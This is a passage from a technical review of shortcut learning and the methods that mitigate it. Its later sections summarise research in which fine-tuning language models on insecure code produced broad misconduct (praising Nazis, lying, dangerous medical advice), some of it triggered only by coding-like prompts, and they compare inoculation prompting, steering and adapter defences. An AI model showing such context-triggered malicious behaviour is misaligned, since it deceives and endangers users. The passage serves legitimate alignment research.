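Training on repainted images alone lowered accuracy by 16 points and did not reduce overall corruption error. The network did better on noise but worse on most kinds of blur and on changes in brightness. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. Training on both repainted images and ordinary photographs worked better. Fine-tuning on the photographs then gave the best accuracy, but lost more than half of the improvement in corruption error.

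### What replaced texture

Work since 2025 disputes both how much ordinary networks rely on texture and what the shape share measures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one feature at a time from ordinary images instead of making two features conflict. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid mainly breaks up the object's overall form, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

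| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic network relies mostly on local shape. The comparison is not quite even, because by their measures the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds false edges between the squares. Their results show that the network can often work with much less texture, but not precisely how much more it relies on shape than on texture. The improvement with modern training is easier to interpret because both networks received the same edits.

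They also found that models trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more accuracy without texture than models trained on everyday photographs. Texture may be the core feature of a field or a residential area, so a developer who repainted those images could remove the feature the model should use.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the shape share as a measure. A model that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same share as one that gets 80% and 20%, so the share can rise only because the model got worse at texture. Many of the original test images were also hard to recognise. People's agreement about the textures was 0.29, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

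The replacement test by Kim and colleagues shows the model clear examples of shape and texture separately and records how high the right label ranks among all its possible answers. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the texture share was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the old one. Three models trained with images that promote shape had a significantly higher shape share than the baseline on the new test, but not on the old one. Three models is a small sample, and Kim and colleagues judged the tests partly by whether the results matched what they expected from each training strategy. The new test also uses different objects for the two features, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture, so it is a more direct measure of what a model can recognise than of what it would choose when shape and texture conflict.

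*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on what repainting failed to change. The researchers used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal in one order and another in a different order, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so a model can tell the animals apart only by how the tiles are arranged. It scores a point only if it recognises both animals in a pair. With nine possible animals, guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs.

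Training on repainted images raised the shape share substantially but had little or no effect on the arrangement score. A model can also have a good arrangement score without such training. Of two transformer networks with similar ImageNet accuracy, one (about 76% accurate) scored 24% and the other (about 75%) scored 78%. Doshi and colleagues also found that removing the conflicting texture from the background of the old test images raised ordinary models' shape shares about as much as training on repainted images did, even though the models were unchanged.

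Repainting therefore probably made the network rely less on texture, which is what choosing the paintings at random should do. But the network could have learned to rely on short pieces of outline rather than on the whole animal, and the original test would count answers based on those pieces as shape-based.

### Pairs of examples with opposite labels

Repainting changes a feature that should not affect the label. A developer can also change the features that should affect it, keep the rest of the example, and reverse the label. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked people to do this with film reviews while changing as little of the text as possible. "A brilliant horror film" might become "a dull horror film". Models trained on only the original or only the edited reviews did badly on the other set,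 but models trained on both sets did well on both.

The method works because the two versions have opposite labels but share everything the editor left alone. An unedited feature therefore matches the label in exactly one version. Suppose editors change only the words that give a verdict on the film, and each review has the three features below. The percentages are invented.

| Feature | Matches the label in the originals | Matches after adding the edited copies |
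|---|---|---|
| Verdict, such as "brilliant" or "dull" | 90% | 90% |
| Viewer's behaviour, such as "I left early" | 80% | 50% |
| Genre | 75% | 50% |

Genre no longer predicts the label, as the developer wanted, but neither does the viewer's behaviour, although leaving early is good evidence that someone disliked the film. Using the behaviour would not improve a model's accuracy on this collection, so a model trained on it would have to guess when a review contains no verdict. If the editors also changed the behaviour in 30% of the pairs, it would match the label in 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59% of cases, still far below the original 80%.

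In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2022) found that counterfactual edits help only with the features they vary, and that a model may neglect other valid features that the editors left unchanged. Editors can also introduce a new shortcut. If they usually make a review negative by inserting "not", the word becomes a better predictor of the label than it is in ordinary writing.

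Generative models can now edit many more examples than people could, but they do not always make the intended change, as with Alavi's automatic background edits. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of a collection's pictures, and a developer adds one copy of each picture with the background edited and the label unchanged. If every edit worked, the background would match in 50% of the combined data. At Alavi's success rates of 14% to 43%, it would still match in about 89% to 76%, so using the background would still help the model predict the labels in training.

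The picture pairs used by Doshi and colleagues avoid part of this problem. Both pictures in a pair are made of the same tiles, so the texture of the tiles cannot differ, however poor the generator is. Few features allow such a guarantee, and the researchers used the pairs only for testing.

### Several shortcuts at once

A developer can break one shortcut's link to the label and leave another intact. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using a dataset they built called UrbanCars. Each picture shows a city or country car on an urban or rural background, next to another object such as a traffic light or a cow. The model has to classify the car, so the background and the extra object are both shortcuts. They found a Whac-A-Mole effect, in which methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on the other.

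Reliance on the remaining shortcut can increase in this way even if the model gives it no more weight than before, as Alavi's additive rule implies. In the earlier example with a 90% core and shortcuts A and B, changing B alone alters 14% of outputs on data like the training set, because B decides the output only when the core and A disagree. Once the developer neutralises A, changing B alters every output.

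Collecting exceptions to several shortcuts at once quickly becomes impractical. If each shortcut independently matches the label in 95% of 8,000 pictures, a given shortcut misleads in about 400 pictures, two given shortcuts both mislead in about 20, and three all mislead in only about one. A developer can avoid this shortage by editing the pictures to set each shortcut's value at random, but has to know about every shortcut and be able to edit it.

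Nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in ordinary photographs. The network trained on repainted images became more sensitive to blur and brightness. The experimenters had not set out to change this, and they discovered it only because they tested the network on damaged images. If a developer randomises the background and reliance on it falls in several training runs, that is good evidence that the new data caused the fall. The result applies only to the background, in pictures like those tested. The developer still does not know which other features the model uses, or whether it now relies on them more.

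## Experiments that change the training objective

Developers can also leave the data unchanged and change what the training procedure minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group of examples in which the shortcut fails has little influence on the weights. Several methods give that group more influence. Others penalise particular weights or refit one part of a trained network.

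### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues used Waterbirds, their pictures of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, to test group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Let L₁ to L₄ be a model's average losses on the four groups of pictures, and p₁ to p₄ the groups' shares of the training data. The two objectives are:

ordinary training: minimise p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + p₄L₄

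group DRO: minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, L₃ and L₄

The losses below are invented, and the shares are roughly those of Waterbirds.

| Group | Share of training data | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| **Average loss** | | **0.09** | **0.16** |
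| **Largest group loss** | | **1.50** | **0.40** |

Model A does better on the first objective and model B on the second. Model A's large loss on waterbirds on land adds only 0.015 to its average loss.

The training procedure keeps a weight for each group. When it processes an example, it raises the weight of that example's group, by more if the loss is high, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. A group whose loss stays high therefore has a growing effect on training until its loss falls. The developer must know the group of every training image, and so must identify the shortcut before using the method.

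### Why regularisation matters

With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for predicting blond hair, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without it. Sagawa and colleagues explain that a large network can fit every training image, if necessary by memorising the rare ones. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so it hardly matters whether the objective is the average loss or the highest group loss.

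They therefore tried two ways of keeping the network from fitting the training data perfectly. One was a strong L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The other was stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| | Ordinary training: training images | Ordinary training: test images | Group DRO: training images | Group DRO: test images |
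|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation helped group DRO but badly hurt ordinary training. A network that cannot fit every example has to make some errors, and the average loss, which ordinary training minimises, is lowest when those errors fall on the smallest group. Group DRO corrects this concentration of errors in one group.

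The smallest group still had the largest gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. This term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the largest group. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

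### Using a first model's errors

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed using a model's mistakes instead:

1. Train an ordinary model for a short time.
2. Collect all the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Make a new training set in which each of these examples appears several times.
4. Train a second model on this set in the ordinary way.

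The method assumes that the first model mostly learns the shortcut, so its errors are mostly examples where the shortcut fails. Suppose the model classifies all the waterbirds on water correctly but gets 40 of the 56 waterbirds on land wrong. If each error appears 20 times in the new set, that set has 816 pictures of waterbirds on land and about 1,060 on water. Without using any background labels, the method has reduced the share of waterbirds pictured on water from 95% to about 56%.

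Liu and colleagues report that Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points across two image tasks and two text tasks, closing 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. But the comparison depends on how carefully each method's settings are chosen. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on the same four tasks and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Ordinary training then did almost as well as Just Train Twice.

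| Method | Group labels on training data? | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 85.5% | 67.6% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 85.6% | 67.5% | 74.1% |
| Class balancing | no | 86.1% | 68.0% | 76.2% |
| Group balancing | yes | 89.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1% | 78.0% | 80.5% |

Class balancing here means sampling each label equally often, and group balancing means discarding examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, group balancing leaves 56 images in each of the four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795, and the background no longer predicts the bird. Group balancing did at least as well as group DRO on Waterbirds, within the variation between runs, and was about seven times faster over the four tasks.

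The exception was MultiNLI, where a model has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and words such as "never" are the shortcut. On this task, group DRO was about nine points better than group balancing. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because the shortcut helps with only a small proportion of the examples. By their counts, about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the listed negation words. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that weighting groups equally failed on this task, with a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. Simple balancing is therefore a good first attempt, but it doesn't always replace group DRO.

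### Retraining the last layer

The methods so far train the whole network differently. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that changing only its last layer can work as well. This layer takes the numbers that the earlier layers compute from an image, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up to give a score for each label. Their procedure has four steps:

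1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Take a small held-out set with equally many examples from each group, and record the numbers that reach the last layer for each example.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to these numbers by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
4. Repeat the fit ten times with different balanced subsets and average the weights.

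Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The earlier layers did not change after ordinary training, so they must already have been computing enough about the bird to classify it.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested the networks on ordinary pictures and on birds against a plain grey background.

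| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognised about 94% of birds once the background was removed. The score for a picture was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird contributes +1 and a land background −1.5. The total is −0.5, so the network classifies the picture as a landbird. If retraining reduces the background's contribution to −0.2, the total becomes +0.8 and the classification is correct, although the network recognises the bird no better than before.

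These networks had first trained on ImageNet and may have learned many of their bird features there. In a test without such pretraining, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut and a harder image in the bottom half as the core feature. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a new last layer could recover the core feature almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. When it matched in 100%, this still worked well if the bottom half showed digits or clothing. It did not work well with cars and trucks, because the shortcut alone was enough to predict every training label and the network had not learned the harder feature.

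Retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on the repainted ImageNet pictures of Geirhos and colleagues raised the share of its decisions based on shape rather than texture from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. Reweighting what a network already computes can therefore only partly change how much it relies on some features.

### Shortcuts spread across layers

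Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the weights given to features, not in the features themselves. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested where in the network the damage occurs. They divided networks into six blocks, with the last layer as the sixth. They trained some blocks on clean data, in which the shortcut did not predict the label, and the others on the same images with the shortcut added to nearly all of them. They trained all the blocks at the same time, so each could adapt to its neighbours.

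The results for a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds are below. The last two error rates are calculated from the reported shares of the damage.

| First five blocks trained on | Last layer trained on | Error on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 2.1% |
| Shortcut data | Shortcut data | 18.2% |
| Shortcut data | Clean data | about 7% |
| Clean data | Shortcut data | about 2% |

A last layer trained on clean data removed about two thirds of the extra error. The share ranged from 67% to 88% across three datasets and four network designs, which fits the success of last-layer retraining. But training the first five blocks on clean data removed nearly all of the extra error, even though the last layer had learned from shortcut data. A last layer can rely on the background only if the earlier layers make the background easy to use. The features therefore contribute to the error,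 and last-layer retraining leaves them in place.

No single block accounted for the whole effect, and its location varied with the shortcut. In a small transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of a watermark, while the fifth accounted for 59% of the encoding of gender in the celebrity photographs. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that developers who want to correct particular layers must choose them separately for each dataset and network.

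### Penalties on weights

A developer who can't label groups might try to remove the shortcut with a general penalty on weights. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied when this works in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* Their models predict an answer from three kinds of features: known causes, which the developer has listed, and unknown causes and shortcuts, which a pretrained network extracts together from the input. Because the developer can't tell the unknown causes from the shortcuts, the simplest penalties apply to both, but not to the known causes.

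Suppose the answer is U₁ + U₂, where both are unknown causes, and a shortcut S equals U₁ + U₂ throughout the training data. These three sets of weights all predict the training answers perfectly:

| Weights on U₁, U₂ and S | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | Sum of squared weights (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

The correct model, in the first row, has the highest penalty by either measure. The L1 penalty is lowest when the model uses only the shortcut, and the L2 penalty is lowest when the shortcut has twice the weight of each cause. If S had instead copied a known cause, the model could have used that cause without penalty, and the weight on S would have gone to zero.

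Experiments with simulated data showed the same pattern. All the penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes. When the shortcut was correlated with unknown causes or was a noisy copy of the answer, L1, L2 and a combination of the two failed. Hong and colleagues present a proof that L2 can only shrink a shortcut's weight, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that L2 increased dependence on the shortcut when it was correlated with unknown causes.

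One method worked in all three cases. It penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the answer. But in the simulations, the researchers set this estimate to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature, so they had already specified which feature was the shortcut. In a small neural network, the penalties did not work well even when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes. On MultiNLI, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on negation words also made the predictions worse.

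This is consistent with the results for group DRO, where the L2 penalty stopped the network from memorising rare examples and the group labels identified the shortcut. Without group labels, the same penalty made worst-group accuracy much lower.

### From accuracy to reliance

Worst-group accuracy puts an upper limit on how much a model relies on the shortcut that defines the groups. If a model gives different answers for the same bird pasted onto land and onto water, one of them must be wrong. The share of birds whose answer changes therefore cannot exceed the error rate on land plus the error rate on water. With a worst-group accuracy of 92.9%, each error rate is at most 7.1%, so changing the background changes at most 14.2% of answers, assuming the birds on the two backgrounds are otherwise alike. This limit covers only reliance on the background, and it is too high to show that this reliance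 has ended.

A low score does not prove that a model has learned the shortcut, either. In the experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, the network trained only on birds against grey had a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% on pictures with backgrounds, close to the ordinary network's 73.8%. It could not have learned from the grey training pictures that water goes with waterbirds, so its errors may have come from the unfamiliar backgrounds.

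Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, measured both accuracy and what the network still encoded. One task was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They selected training images so that diagnosis and sex were paired the same way in 95% of them, which made sex a shortcut. They reversed this pairing in one of the test sets.

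The networks reduce each X-ray to four numbers. One classifier predicts the diagnosis from the first two, and another predicts the patient's sex from the other two. Feature disentanglement adds a penalty when the two pairs are statistically related, which should push information about sex out of the first pair. Rebalancing instead repeats examples of the rare combinations of diagnosis and sex in the training data. The researchers then tested whether the first pair still contained information about sex by trying to predict sex from it, where guessing would be right half the time.

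| Method | AUC for the diagnosis, link reversed | Sex recovered from the diagnosis numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance-correlation penalty and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.85 | 52% |

Distance correlation and mutual information measure how strongly the pairs are related. Rebalancing was as good as the best methods when judged by AUC alone, since scores varied by several points between training runs. But it left much more information about sex in the two numbers used for the diagnosis. As with any probe, this does not prove that the diagnosis depends on sex. Low figures are more informative, because the diagnosis depends only on those two numbers. If they contain almost no information about sex, the diagnosis can hardly vary with sex.

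Disentanglement also improved diagnosis from eye scans in which an artificial filter pattern served as the shortcut. When the link between the pattern and the diagnosis was reversed, AUC was 0.74 for ordinary training, 0.90 for rebalancing and 0.98 for rebalancing with the distance-correlation penalty. Both rebalancing methods used the value of the shortcut for every training image.

### Correcting for chest drains

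A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, and doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain. A model can therefore detect the drain instead of the disease. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) approach this as a calibration problem. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the disease occurs. If 75% of training patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, but only 25% of those without a drain do, a well-calibrated model has to start from a higher risk whenever it detects a drain.

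They correct each group's scores to what they would be if the disease were equally common in both. The simplest version divides the predicted odds by the odds of disease in the patient's group. Suppose a patient with a drain has a predicted risk of 60%, which is odds of 1.5. Dividing by the group's odds of 3 gives odds of 0.5, or a risk of 33%. A patient without a drain and with a predicted risk of 40% has odds of 0.67. Dividing by that group's odds of 1/3 gives odds of 2, or a risk of 67%, so the second patient now has the higher score.

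The table gives results for a DenseNet, a standard image network, on the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays. "Drain agrees" compares patients who have both the disease and a drain with patients who have neither. "Drain misleads" compares patients who have only the disease with patients who have only a drain.

| Method | AUC, drain agrees | AUC, drain misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.23 |
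| Last-layer retraining | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary training, then recalibration | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Recalibration uses only the model's final score and whether the patient has a drain. If the score had reflected only the drain, the result would have been 0.5, so the score must have also contained some information about the lung. Last-layer retraining did much worse here than on Waterbirds, and Kina and Petersen conclude that it may be unnecessary.

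Recalibration helps less than the table suggests. The formula never changes how the model ranks two patients who both have drains or both lack them, so it makes the model no better at detecting untreated pneumothorax among patients without a drain. The network still responds to the drain, and the correction offsets only the average effect. With MedImageInsight, a large pretrained medical model, recalibration gave an AUC of 0.73 when the drain agreed with the diagnosis and 0.90 when it misled. The correction may have gone too far, or untreated pneumothorax may be easier to see. The evidence is also limited, because each test set had only 100 images and another model supplied most of the CheXpert drain labels.

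### What the developer has to know in advance

| Method | Information the developer must supply |
|---|---|
| Group DRO and group balancing | The group of every training and validation example |
| Just Train Twice | The group of every validation example |
| Last-layer retraining | The group of every example in a small held-out set |
| Weight penalties | A list of known causes and, for the most reliable version, an estimate of each feature's effect |
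| Feature disentanglement | The value of the shortcut in every training image |
| Recalibration | The value of the shortcut in every validation image and for every new patient |

Just Train Twice appears to need the fewest labels, but a developer still needs validation labels to choose how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong. The developer can't produce those labels without first thinking of the shortcut. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, all seven methods they compared lost between 10 and 24 points of worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice fell to an average worst-group accuracy of 54.4%, below the 57.9% of ordinary training.

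## Experiments on fine-tuning language models

An image classifier chooses among a few labels, but a language model can write any text, and no set of examples covers more than a tiny part of what people may ask it. Developers usually start with a model that already writes fluently and fine-tune it, training it further on a small set of prompts and replies. These examples show what to write in the cases they include, but not how far that behaviour should extend or which feature of a prompt should trigger it.

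### Insecure code and broad misconduct

In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on examples in which a user asked for Python code and the reply contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the replies did not warn of them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

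Several rules fit the training examples equally well, and they differ only on other prompts:

| Rule the model could learn | Request for code | Question about making money | Same question, with the answer to go in a code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code | insecure code | harmless answer | harmless answer |
| Act maliciously if the prompt looks like a coding task | insecure code | harmless answer | harmful answer |
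| Always act maliciously | insecure code | harmful answer | harmful answer |

Betley and colleagues trained two kinds of control model. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users now requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither showed broad misconduct in the original tests. Since the insecure replies were identical, the change in the users' messages must have caused the difference in behavior. Betley and colleagues suggested that a model can fit the educational examples without representing the assistant as malicious.

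Dubiński and colleagues retested the educational control with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. They asked eight open questions 100 times each and had other language models judge the answers. Almost no answers were misaligned when they asked the questions plainly, but 7.1% were when they surrounded each question with remarks about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. The educational context in the training data had therefore not entirely prevented GPT-4.1 from giving misaligned answers when a prompt resembled that data. In GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, the same remarks produced only 0.3% misaligned answers.

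### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turns the effect of the educational context into a method. The developer instructs the model in the training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes it as usual, and leaves the instruction out afterwards.

In the simplest test, GPT-4.1 learned from maths problems whose solutions were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts had no added instruction, the model later answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English and often in capitals, although the fine-tuning data contained no English replies. When the prompts included an instruction to use capitals instead, it later wrote Spanish in ordinary letters.

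They repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the share of replies that showed exactly one of the two habits, so it leaves out replies in capitalised Spanish and ordinary English.

| Instruction in training | Prompt after training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "You are a helpful assistant." | 1% | 3% |
| Speak Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | 35% | 4% |
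| Speak Spanish | The same, plus "Be concise." | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0% | 100% |
| Use capitals | The same, plus "Be concise." | 0% | 96% |

Adding "Be concise" to the prompt more than doubled the share of English replies written in capitals, so how often the model behaved as intended also depended on the prompt.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the unwanted habit less surprising, so training has less to change. With the usual logarithmic loss, training raises a choice's score in proportion to one minus its current probability. Suppose the untrained model would rarely use Spanish or capitals for a maths problem. The probabilities below are invented.

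| Choice in the training reply | Probability, no instruction | Push to learn it | Probability, told to speak Spanish | Push to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1% | 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Capitals | 1% | 0.99 | 1% | 0.99 |

With the instruction, nearly all of the pressure on the weights is to produce capitals.

Another experiment supports this account. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German replies with "You are Alice" in the prompt, and it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same training made it speak German as Bob too, so the instruction confined German to Alice only when the model had already learned to answer in German as Alice. The method worked much less well when Alice wrote in capitals, and Tan and colleagues cannot fully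 explain when it succeeds.

Inoculating models by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts also greatly reduced the broad misconduct for three datasets, including the insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow task. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion weights each.

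Suppressing a habit does not teach the model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used greatest common divisor problems to test models that tend to agree with users' false claims. After inoculation, the models rarely both corrected the claim and gave the right answer.

### Adding or removing internal directions

Developers can also directly change a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute from the text. Researchers can often find a direction that corresponds to a trait, meaning that activations lie further along it when the model shows the trait.

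Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds such a direction during fine-tuning. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Shifting the Gradient*. The developer collects replies that show the trait and replies that show its opposite, runs the model on both sets, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

v = (average activation on "evil" replies) − (average activation on "not evil" replies)

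During fine-tuning, the developer adds a vector v, scaled by a strength ε, to the activation h at one layer. The developer stops adding it after training.

To see why this can work, suppose the loss on an evil training reply is the squared distance between 3 and the activation's level along v, which is 0 in the untrained model.

| Amount added | Loss before training | Change the weights learn | Level once the developer stops adding v |
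|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 7 | 16 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose fitting the fine-tuning data requires a trait at strength 3. If the developer adds 2 during training, the weights have to supply only the remaining 1. Adding 7 overshoots, so training pushes the weights away from the trait.

Grant and colleagues found signs of the second case in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering reversed the training signal's push along the evil direction and could raise the loss, whereas inoculation prompts lowered the loss and brought the push close to zero. The idea that the weights no longer need to learn the trait therefore fits inoculation better than it fits strong steering, but it doesn't fully explain either. When the researchers removed this part of the training signal, steering still helped, but less, and inoculation worked as well as before.

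The table gives their scores, from 0 to 100, for how evil the model's answers were after fine-tuning. It also gives the share of the model's text in capitals after training on evil replies written entirely in capitals. The capitals represent a harmless habit that the developer wants to keep.

| Method | Moderately evil data | Very evil data | Capitals learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.3 | 91.7 | 99.4% |
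| Inoculation prompting | 2.0 | 31.6 | 54.8% |
| Preventative steering | 1.3 | 33.3 | 50.8% |

The researchers chose the strength of each method so that the two would have a similar effect on learning capitals. Stronger settings stopped almost all of the evil behaviour but also kept the model from learning capitals. The methods differed more when the model was already evil. Compared with continued training on very evil data without a defence, steering lowered the score by 61.0 points and inoculation lowered it by 0.7.

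Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted directions during training. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Inoculation Adapters*. The developer compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and extracts the main directions of change. A person or another model then reads the texts that most strongly activate each direction and selects those that represent the unwanted concept. In a new fine-tuning run, the computer removes the selected directions from the activations. For a single direction q of length 1, the calculation is:

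h′ = h − (h · q)q

If h is (4, 3) and q is (0, 1), the result is (4, 0). The removal also applies when the computer calculates the weight updates, so training cannot fit the replies by using that direction. It may still use another direction that carries similar information, much as a model can use a proxy for a deleted column. After training, the developer stops removing the directions.

### Inoculation adapters

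Riché and colleagues compared these methods with one of their own. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and detach again. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted behaviour.
2. Attach it, keep its weights fixed, and train a second adapter on the task data, which show both wanted and unwanted behaviour.
3. Discard the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

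The first adapter already supplies the unwanted behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. A frozen adapter with random weights did not help, so attaching extra weights was not enough. Riché and colleagues also tried two versions with gates, which learn how strongly to apply the first adapter to each piece of text.

The experiments compared all the methods on nine tasks. In one, the wanted behaviour was answering in French and the unwanted behaviour was the broad misconduct that comes from training on dangerous sports advice. On average, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted behaviour strongly but kept less wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. One gated version kept about as much wanted behaviour as steering and suppressed more unwanted behaviour. Concept ablation gave a worse trade-off than the adapters.

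The results varied greatly between tasks, and the confidence intervals for the averages are wide, so it is unclear how much better the adapters are. On four tasks, the researchers reported the best of three versions each of prompting and steering, which favoured those methods. The comparison with concept ablation was less direct, because they took the unwanted directions from their own adapter instead of from a model fine-tuned on the task.

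The adapters' advantage was clearer for behaviour that the model could not produce when instructed. In one task, every training reply was French text in a cipher that the model could not write on request. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With the adapters, the model learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, although this training included no unencoded French.

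### When the prompt becomes a feature

A model that has learned a behaviour with an instruction in its prompt may show that behaviour again when given a similar instruction. The prompt is then a feature the model relies on.

Dubiński and colleagues measured this kind of reliance after fine-tuning models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked their eight questions both plainly and with an instruction to answer in a Python template.

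| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, Python template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
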